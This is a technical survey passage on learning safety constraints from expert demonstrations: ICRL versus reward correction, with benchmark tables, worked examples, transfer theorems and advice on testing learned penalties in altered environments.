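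The benchmark has four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation and manipulation problems. Each method learned from 40 human demonstrations per task and ran with three random seeds. The table gives the average safety cost per episode, with the average reward in brackets. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* ran ICRL in two settings, and the table shows the one with the lower cost. VICRL is a variant that infers a probability distribution over constraints, and SAC-GAIL imitates the demonstrations without using the task reward.

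| Method | Reach a goal | Circle | Press a button | Push a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 (11.4) | 0 (24.3) | 0 (14.1) | 0 (7.5) |
| SAC, no safety information | 49.2 (27.5) | 392.2 (58.8) | 299.3 (19.5) | 245.4 (1.5) |
| ICRL | 42.8 (−0.5) | 34.1 (8.2) | 145.9 (−15.8) | 178.8 (1.2) |
| VICRL | 63.0 (21.9) | 5.5 (26.3) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 55.8 (−9.1) |
| SAC-GAIL | 44.8 (7.2) | 34.0 (11.9) | 98.2 (0.1) | 88.0 (0.8) |
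| SafeQIL | 34.2 (5.3) | 29.3 (27.1) | 70.1 (−3.8) | 57.2 (−0.6) |

The humans incurred no cost, and no learner matched this on any task. SafeQIL cut the cost of unconstrained SAC by 30% to 93%, but it earned less than half the human reward on every task except the circle. VICRL did best on the circle, where it nearly matched the humans in both cost and reward. On the goal task it was less safe than SAC, which had no safety information. Results also varied widely between seeds. On the button task, SafeQIL's cost of 70.1 had a standard deviation of 73.0.

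The cap on estimated values seems to make SafeQIL more consistent, but not safer on average. Removing it lowered the mean cost on the goal task from 34.2 to 29.0 but raised the standard deviation from 2.7 to 14.0. Both differences are uncertain because there were only three seeds.

### What demonstrations cannot reveal

Kim and colleagues point out that demonstrations give no reason to prefer one constraint over another if the two differ only in states the expert never visits. Suppose a household robot learns from someone who never enters the cellar because the task doesn't require it. The recordings would look the same whether the cellar was safe or dangerous. This hardly matters for the demonstrated task, since the robot has no reason to enter the cellar either, but it matters once the robot has a different task.

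ICRL can also miss a constraint when obeying it does not reduce the expert's reward. In Yue, Li and Liu's analysis, the inferred constraint has to forbid an unused action only if that action would earn more reward than the expert's behaviour. Without entropy regularisation, the shortcut and the long path in the running example earn the same reward, so ICRL need not forbid the shortcut even if the expert always takes the long path. With entropy regularisation, the expert's preference for one of two equally rewarding routes is evidence of a constraint.

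Finally, both ICRL and reward correction attribute every deviation from the known reward to safety. If the designer believes the long path is worth 3 when it is worth 2, the learner can still copy the expert by subtracting 2.07 from the shortcut and 1 from the long path. The policy is correct, but the inferred cost function marks the safe route as partly unsafe.

| What the designer knows | Remedy | What must be realizable | How failure shows |
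|---|---|---|---|
| The safety cost, and ideally the limit | Constrained IRL | The expert's policy, by a reward in the class when the constraint applies | The policy error levels off above zero, or the learner's cost follows a wrong limit |
| Which features are unsafe | Add them to the reward class and loosen the bound | The expert's policy, by a penalised reward in the class, up to potential shaping | The weights stay on the bound and the learner is unsafe more often than the expert |
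| The reward, when the aim is to copy the expert on this task | Reward correction | The penalty: $-\lambda^*c^*$ must lie in the correction's range | The correction stays at the edge of its range and unsafe actions remain too frequent |
| The reward, when the designer wants an explicit constraint | ICRL, preferably with several tasks | The safety cost, by a function in the constraint class | The learner is less safe than the expert, or the constraint blocks harmless behaviour |

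## Whether behaviour that is safe in training stays safe elsewhere

An unconstrained learner that copies the expert perfectly has learned a penalty of the right size for one environment. The right size depends on the rewards, the dynamics and the safety limit. If any of these changes, an expert bound by the constraint adapts its policy, but the learner keeps the old penalty.

### Closing the long path

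In the running example, the penalised reward is 0 for staying, $-0.07$ for the shortcut and 2 for the long path. With these rewards the learner takes the shortcut 10% of the time, as the expert does. If the long path closes after training, the softmax weights of the two remaining actions are 1 for staying and 0.932 for the shortcut, so the learner takes the shortcut 48% of the time. The limit is still 10%, and an expert who obeyed it would stay 90% of the time.

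The penalty kept the learner off the shortcut mainly because the long path was so much better. Even with the penalty, the shortcut was almost as attractive as staying. Without the long path, keeping the shortcut's share at 10% would require lowering its reward to $\ln(0.1/0.9)\approx-2.20$, which takes a penalty of 4.20 instead of 2.07.

The expert's policy is still realizable in the new environment, since a goal weight of 2 and a shortcut weight of $-4.20$ produce it. But no single reward works in both environments, because in one the shortcut has to be worth 0.07 less than staying, and in the other 2.20 less. Realizability therefore depends on the environment as well as the expert, and a reward class that passes the realizability test in training may still yield a reward that is unsafe elsewhere.

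A learner that has the constraint avoids this problem. Given a goal weight of 2 and the 10% limit, it solves the constrained problem again when the path closes, which in effect recalculates the multiplier. A learner that has inferred the constraint with ICRL also avoids the problem, because the inferred cost and limit remain correct.

### A correction that works only in the source environment

Yue and colleagues compare reward correction with ICRL when the learner trains in a source environment and then acts in a different target environment. Their main example has a hard constraint and two paths, one of which crosses a forbidden cell. The expert takes the safe path although it earns less. To explain this choice, reward correction lowers the forbidden cell's reward. With the example's free parameter set to 0.5 here, the correction is $-1.5$.

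| | Unsafe path | Safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Source: reward | 2 | 1 |
| Source: reward after correction | 0.5 | 1 |
| Target: reward | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Target: reward after correction | 1 | 0.5 |

The correction makes the safe path better in the source but not in the target, where the unsafe path has gained 0.5 and the safe path has lost 0.5. ICRL would instead learn that the cell is forbidden, and no change in reward can outweigh a hard constraint.

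An appendix gives a worked example on a grid of ten cells with a discount factor of 0.7. The goal is worth 10, and the forbidden cell lies on the direct route. At the cell where the routes divide, a correction of $-3$ makes the direct route worth 1.9 and the detour 2.4, so the agent takes the detour. In the target environment, the goal is worth 20 and the agent's moves are partly random in four of the cells. The direct route is then worth 6.8 and the detour 4.0, so the agent takes the direct route through the forbidden cell.

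The higher goal reward alone would have caused this failure. Without randomness, the detour in the target would be worth 4.8, still less than 6.8. The detour takes longer, so discounting makes it less valuable, and doubling the goal reward doubles that difference. The smallest sufficient penalty therefore doubles, from 2.5 to 5. In the running example, a higher goal reward does little harm while the long path is open, because both routes reach the goal equally fast.

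Theorem 5.3 in Yue and colleagues states the general condition. Let $Q$ be the value of an action in the source after the correction, and let $Q'$ be its value in the target with the same correction. In the source, the expert's action $a_E$ has to be at least as good as the unsafe action $a_C$. The learner nevertheless chooses $a_C$ in the target if the move raises its value by enough to make up the difference:

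$$\bigl[Q'(a_C)-Q(a_C)\bigr]-\bigl[Q'(a_E)-Q(a_E)\bigr]\;>\;Q(a_E)-Q(a_C),$$

and if the corresponding inequality holds against every other action. On the ten-cell grid, the direct route gains 4.9 and the detour gains 1.6, while the original difference was only 0.5. The theorem identifies when a correction fails. It does not show that every correction fails, and a target that makes the unsafe action less rewarding may be perfectly safe.

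### What the guarantee for ICRL covers

For ICRL, Lemma 5.2 guarantees that a hard constraint learned in the source environment also prevents some unsafe actions in the target environment. The guarantee covers a state-action pair only if, in both environments, taking that action would earn more reward than the expert's behaviour. Yue and colleagues assume that at least one such pair exists.

This assumption matters in the running example. Suppose the shortcut is banned completely and there is no entropy regularisation. ICRL then does not learn to forbid the shortcut, because the long path earns just as much and the expert never had to turn down a higher reward to stay safe. When the long path closes, the shortcut earns 2 more than staying, and the learned constraint does not stop the agent from taking it. The lemma does not rule this out, because the overlap is empty and the lemma therefore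 does not apply.

The proof also assumes that the inferred cost falls on the forbidden action itself. Suppose an expert never crosses a lawn, and crossing it is the only way to reach a certain gate in the source environment. A cost for being at the gate then explains the demonstrations as well as a cost for crossing the lawn. If crossing the lawn leads to a different gate in the target environment, the cost for being at the original gate no longer forbids crossing. The guarantee is therefore more secure when only the rewards change than when the dynamics change too.

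### Experiments on transfer

Yue and colleagues tested both methods in four 49-cell gridworlds. The agent had to reach a goal without entering forbidden cells, each of which had a cost of 1. In the source environments, the agent moved at random 5% of the time and the reward for reaching the goal was 1. In the target environments, it moved at random 10% of the time and the reward was 2, 7, 7 and 15 respectively. They ran each method with three random seeds.

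In the source environments, reward correction reached the expert's reward and cost in fewer iterations than ICRL. In the target environments, the reward correction policies entered forbidden cells, while the costs of the ICRL policies converged to zero and their rewards approached the expert's. The theory predicts this, but the targets favoured ICRL. Every target kept the same forbidden cells as in training and made the goal more valuable, which is the change a fixed penalty handles worst.

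A further test on the first gridworld changed only the goal reward and used a soft constraint with a limit of 0.015. Reward correction remained safe when the goal was worth 1, 1.2 or 1.4, but not when it was worth 1.6, 1.8 or 2. The ICRL cost function remained safe at all six values. This test is more informative than the main comparison because it isolates one change and shows how small that change can be and still make reward correction unsafe.

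The only continuous task was Blocked Half-Cheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot must stay out of part of the horizontal axis. The target multiplied the rewards by 1.1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the robot's observations. Reward correction again learned faster in the source but failed to prevent violations in the target, where the ICRL constraint transferred better. One robot and three seeds provide only weak evidence about continuous control, and the experiment does not separate the effect of changing the rewards from that of adding noise.

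### Whether a larger penalty would help

In the two-path example, a larger penalty, such as a correction of $-3$, would have worked in both environments, but the demonstrations do not single it out. They show only that the unsafe path must lose more than 1, so corrections of $-1.5$, $-3$ and $-100$ fit them equally well. Someone has to choose among these, and the smallest safe choice depends on the target environment, which the demonstrations do not describe.

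With a soft constraint and entropy regularisation, the demonstrations determine a penalty that suits the training environment, which is 2.07 in the running example. If a designer raised it to 4.20, the learner would stay within the 10% limit even with the long path closed. With that path open, it would take the shortcut only 1.3% of the time, so it would no longer copy the expert. Its average reward would fall only from 1.785 to 1.765.

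Deliberately setting the penalty too high is therefore a reasonable precaution when safety matters more than exact imitation and a good safe alternative exists. It still requires estimating the worst environment the learner will face. If the path closes and the goal's reward also rises from 2 to 4, the necessary penalty is 6.20, so 4.20 is again too small.

### Which rewards transfer

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour asked what IRL must recover for a reward to work in new environments. They say that IRL generalises to a set of dynamics and safety limits if, in each combination, all the rewards it could return lead to the same optimal behaviour. Theorem 4.12 assumes that IRL includes the safety constraint, that the expert is realizable, and that there is a regulariser such as entropy. Under these conditions, IRL generalises to all dynamics close to the original and to all safety limits if and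 only if every reward it could return equals the expert's reward plus a constant.

The requirement is so strict partly because a potential-shaping term is harmless only under the dynamics for which it was calculated. Suppose again that the shortcut leads through a cell of its own, and that a penalty of 2.30 on the cell replaces the penalty of 2.07 on the decision. If the dynamics change so that the agent skips the cell half the time, the expected penalty halves and the learner takes the shortcut 24% of the time, compared with 10% if the penalty were on the decision. The proof of the theorem relies on the same effect, because near any given dynamics there are two others under which only the expert's reward, up to a constant, works both times.

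Changing the limit causes a different failure. The unconstrained learner in the running example takes the shortcut 10% of the time whatever the limit is. If the limit tightens to 1%, the learner exceeds it tenfold. If the limit rises to 50%, an expert with the constraint would take the shortcut 46.8% of the time, so the learner is needlessly cautious. The expert's own reward works with either limit if the learner has the constraint.

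When the reward class is unrestricted and there is more than one state, IRL never meets the requirement, because it cannot rule out the shaping terms. Restricting the class can solve this. Proposition 4.14 gives the formal version of the rank condition under which constrained IRL recovers the expert's reward. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose columns are the reward features, and let $\Xi$ be the matrix whose columns span the shaping terms and the safety costs. The condition is

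$$\operatorname{rank}[\Phi,\Xi]=\operatorname{rank}\Phi+\operatorname{rank}\Xi.$$

In the running example, $\Xi$ has rank 2, from the constant rewards and the cost of the shortcut. With a single feature for the goal, $\Phi$ has rank 1 and the combined matrix has rank 3, so the condition holds and constrained IRL recovers the goal weight of 2. Adding a feature for the shortcut raises the rank of $\Phi$ to 2, but the combined rank cannot exceed 3 because there are only three actions, so the condition fails. Constrained IRL may then return any shortcut weight from $-2.07$ upwards. These weights all give the expert's policy under the 10% limit, but different policies once the limit changes.

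The feature that lets an unconstrained learner copy the expert therefore prevents constrained IRL from identifying a reward that transfers. Checking the rank condition requires knowing the transition probabilities and the safety costs, a requirement that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour list as a limitation.

Theorem 4.12 covers all nearby dynamics and all limits at once, so a learned reward that does not meet the theorem's condition can still work in its intended environment. The theorem is a reason to test the reward in that environment, but it does not prove that the reward will fail there.

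### Transfer with finite demonstrations

Theorem 4.12 assumes exact knowledge of the expert's policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) drops this assumption for problems without safety constraints. It calls a learned reward $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under each of those dynamics, the learned reward's optimal policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for the expert's true reward.

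Earlier work had shown that two experts with the same reward but different dynamics can determine that reward up to a constant. This requires the shaping terms of the two environments to share only constants, which can be checked with another rank condition. The 2024 paper gives an example where the condition holds and the learned reward is still badly wrong. It has two states, with a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, actions don't affect where the agent goes. In the second, one action in state 0 has a very small effect. The experts therefore behave almost identically whatever the reward is, and the exact opposite of the true reward explains the behaviour of both almost perfectly.

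In a third environment, the agent can either stay in state 0 or move permanently to state 1. An agent trained on the reversed reward mostly stays in state 0 and loses 4.81 out of about 16.2. This reported loss matches the dynamics described here, but the paper's main text gives slightly different dynamics, under which the loss would be only about 1.1.

The rank condition doesn't detect the problem because it is either met or not, and the slightest difference between two environments is enough to meet it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with principal angles, which measure how far apart the two sets of shaping terms are. They prove that a reward learned from two experts transfers to any dynamics if the experts' environments differ enough. A reward learned from a single expert transfers to small changes in the dynamics. Given $K$ experts, their algorithm takes a number of steps proportional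 to $K^2/\hat\varepsilon^2$ to find, with high probability, a reward under which each expert is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal.

These results do not help a learner that ignores a safety constraint, because they assume that one reward explains the expert in every environment, at least approximately. If the learner in the running example received demonstrations with the long path open and with it closed, the penalty would have to be both 2.07 and 4.20.

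The criterion also ignores safety. It is the largest loss of reward over a set of dynamics, which Villin and colleagues also use to measure transfer. When the long path closes, the best unconstrained policy for the expert's true reward takes the shortcut 88% of the time. The learner that takes it 48% of the time exceeds the safety limit nearly fivefold, but by this criterion it falls 0.47 short because it is too cautious.

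Yue and colleagues adapt $\varepsilon$-transferability to inferred hard constraints. Their Theorem 5.7 bounds the loss in the target environment in terms of the error in the inferred cost and the difference between the two environments' dynamics, measured with principal angles. It assumes that the true constraint is the same in both environments. The bound is hard to use in practice because one of its terms is divided by a constant that shrinks exponentially with the horizon. With $\gamma=0.9$, an entropy weight of 1 and rewards of at most 1, this constant includes a factor of about two billionths.

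### Inferred constraints also depend on the dynamics

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the constraint ICRL learns can depend on how the agent moves. For a driver who must not hit a tree, the failure set consists of the states in which the car has hit it. The backward reachable tube also includes the states in which the driver can no longer avoid a crash, so it is the complement of the viability kernel that Massiani and colleagues use.

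A safe expert never enters the failure set or the tube. Qadri and colleagues prove that the optimal policies are the same whether the rule is to avoid the failure set or the tube, so demonstrations cannot distinguish the two rules. They then show which rule an ideal form of ICRL learns.

1. The first policy has no constraint and includes an entropy bonus, so it visits every state.
2. The expert also has an entropy bonus and visits every state outside the tube.
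3. The best classifier for telling the two apart gives each state the logarithm of the learner's visits divided by the expert's. This is infinite exactly where the expert never goes, which is the tube.

The second step is an idealisation. If the expert cannot reach a safe area without hitting an obstacle, the classifier marks that area as unsafe too. Real experts also leave many reachable states unvisited, though demonstrations of several tasks reduce this problem.

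The experiment simulated two cars and a round obstacle, with about 200 combinations of start and goal. One car could turn and change speed about twice as strongly as the other. Qadri and colleagues calculated the true tube for each car and compared it with the constraint learned by Kim and colleagues' method. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, and the less agile car had the larger one. For a very agile car, the tube is almost the same as the obstacle, which may be why earlier experiments seemed to recover the true constraint.

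A constraint learned from one car can therefore be wrong for another. An agile car that uses a constraint learned from a sluggish car stays farther from the tree than it needs to. So does a sluggish car that uses a constraint from a moderately agile one, because it has to avoid the other car's tube and not just the tree. An agile car that starts inside the sluggish car's tube may have no permitted policy, even though it could easily swerve. A sluggish car can use a constraint from a very agile car without these problems if it plans far enough ahead. Qadri and colleagues derived these cases from the sizes of the sets and did not train policies to test them.

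All of these errors make the policy too cautious. The tube always contains the failure set, so a policy that avoids the tube also avoids failure, as long as the learned constraint is accurate and the obstacle has not moved. A reward penalty that is too small makes the policy not cautious enough. For a designer worried mainly about safety, this result is therefore a much weaker argument against ICRL than the failures of reward correction are against a penalty.

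Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint under each of several dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. This intersection would approach the failure set if the constraints were perfect, but if even one of them wrongly permits a dangerous state, the intersection permits it too. If five learned constraints each miss an independent random 5% of the failure set, their intersection misses about 23% of it.

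### Soft constraints lose the guarantee

When the constraint is soft, an inferred cost function can also become unsafe in a new environment. Yue and colleagues give an example in which the true cost of a cell is 1 and the limit is 0.8 (all figures here omit a common discount factor). The expert avoids the route through the cell. Any inferred cost above 0.8 explains this, and ICRL may return 0.85. In the target environment, the same route leads through the cell only 90% of the time. Its true expected cost is 0.9, which is still too high, but its inferred expected cost is only 0.765, so the learner takes the route.

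The inferred cost keeps one advantage because its value for a given policy does not depend on the reward, so a more valuable goal cannot offset it. Changes in the dynamics or in the expert's policy still affect both methods. Yue and colleagues recover a guarantee for soft constraints only if the dynamics stay the same and the source's optimal policies remain optimal in the target. These conditions exclude most of the changes that make transfer difficult.

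### Tests before deployment

Neither a penalty nor an inferred constraint is safe in every new environment, so it makes sense to test the learner in altered versions of the training environment. This is best done in simulation, because a failed test means unsafe behaviour. The following table shows the results for the running example's unconstrained learner, with its penalty fixed at 2.07. A learner with the correct reward and the 10% limit would take the shortcut 10% of the time in every row.

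| Change after training | Use of the shortcut | Penalty that would meet the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.07 |
| Goal worth 4 instead of 2 | 11% | 2.18 |
| Long path worth 1 instead of 2 | 20% | 2.88 |
| One in five trips on the long path ends up on the shortcut | 28% | 10.0 |
| Long path closed | 48% | 4.20 |
| Long path closed and goal worth 4 | 87% | 6.20 |

This learner is not robust to blocking the safe route, and it does even worse when the goal reward changes as well. Changing only the goal reward would suggest that it is robust. Tests should therefore include combinations of changes, and they should block the route the expert used most, because the penalty was fitted with that route available.

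Changing the dynamics can change the necessary penalty even more. When the long path sometimes leads onto the shortcut, the learned penalty also makes the long path less attractive, so the learner deliberately chooses the shortcut more often. To keep within the limit, an agent would have to stay where it is about half the time, which requires a penalty almost five times as large as the learned one.

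Each test should record the safety cost separately from the reward. With the long path closed, the unconstrained learner earns an average reward of 0.96, while a learner that obeys the limit earns 0.20. Ranking the learners by reward alone would put the unsafe one first. The reward is still worth recording, because an inferred constraint that is too strict shows up as a low reward with no safety cost.

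The number of trials needed depends on the violation limit. A few dozen decisions are enough to distinguish a violation rate of 48% from one of 10%. If the limit is 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 independent decisions without a violation in each changed environment to be 95% confident that the true rate there is below the limit.
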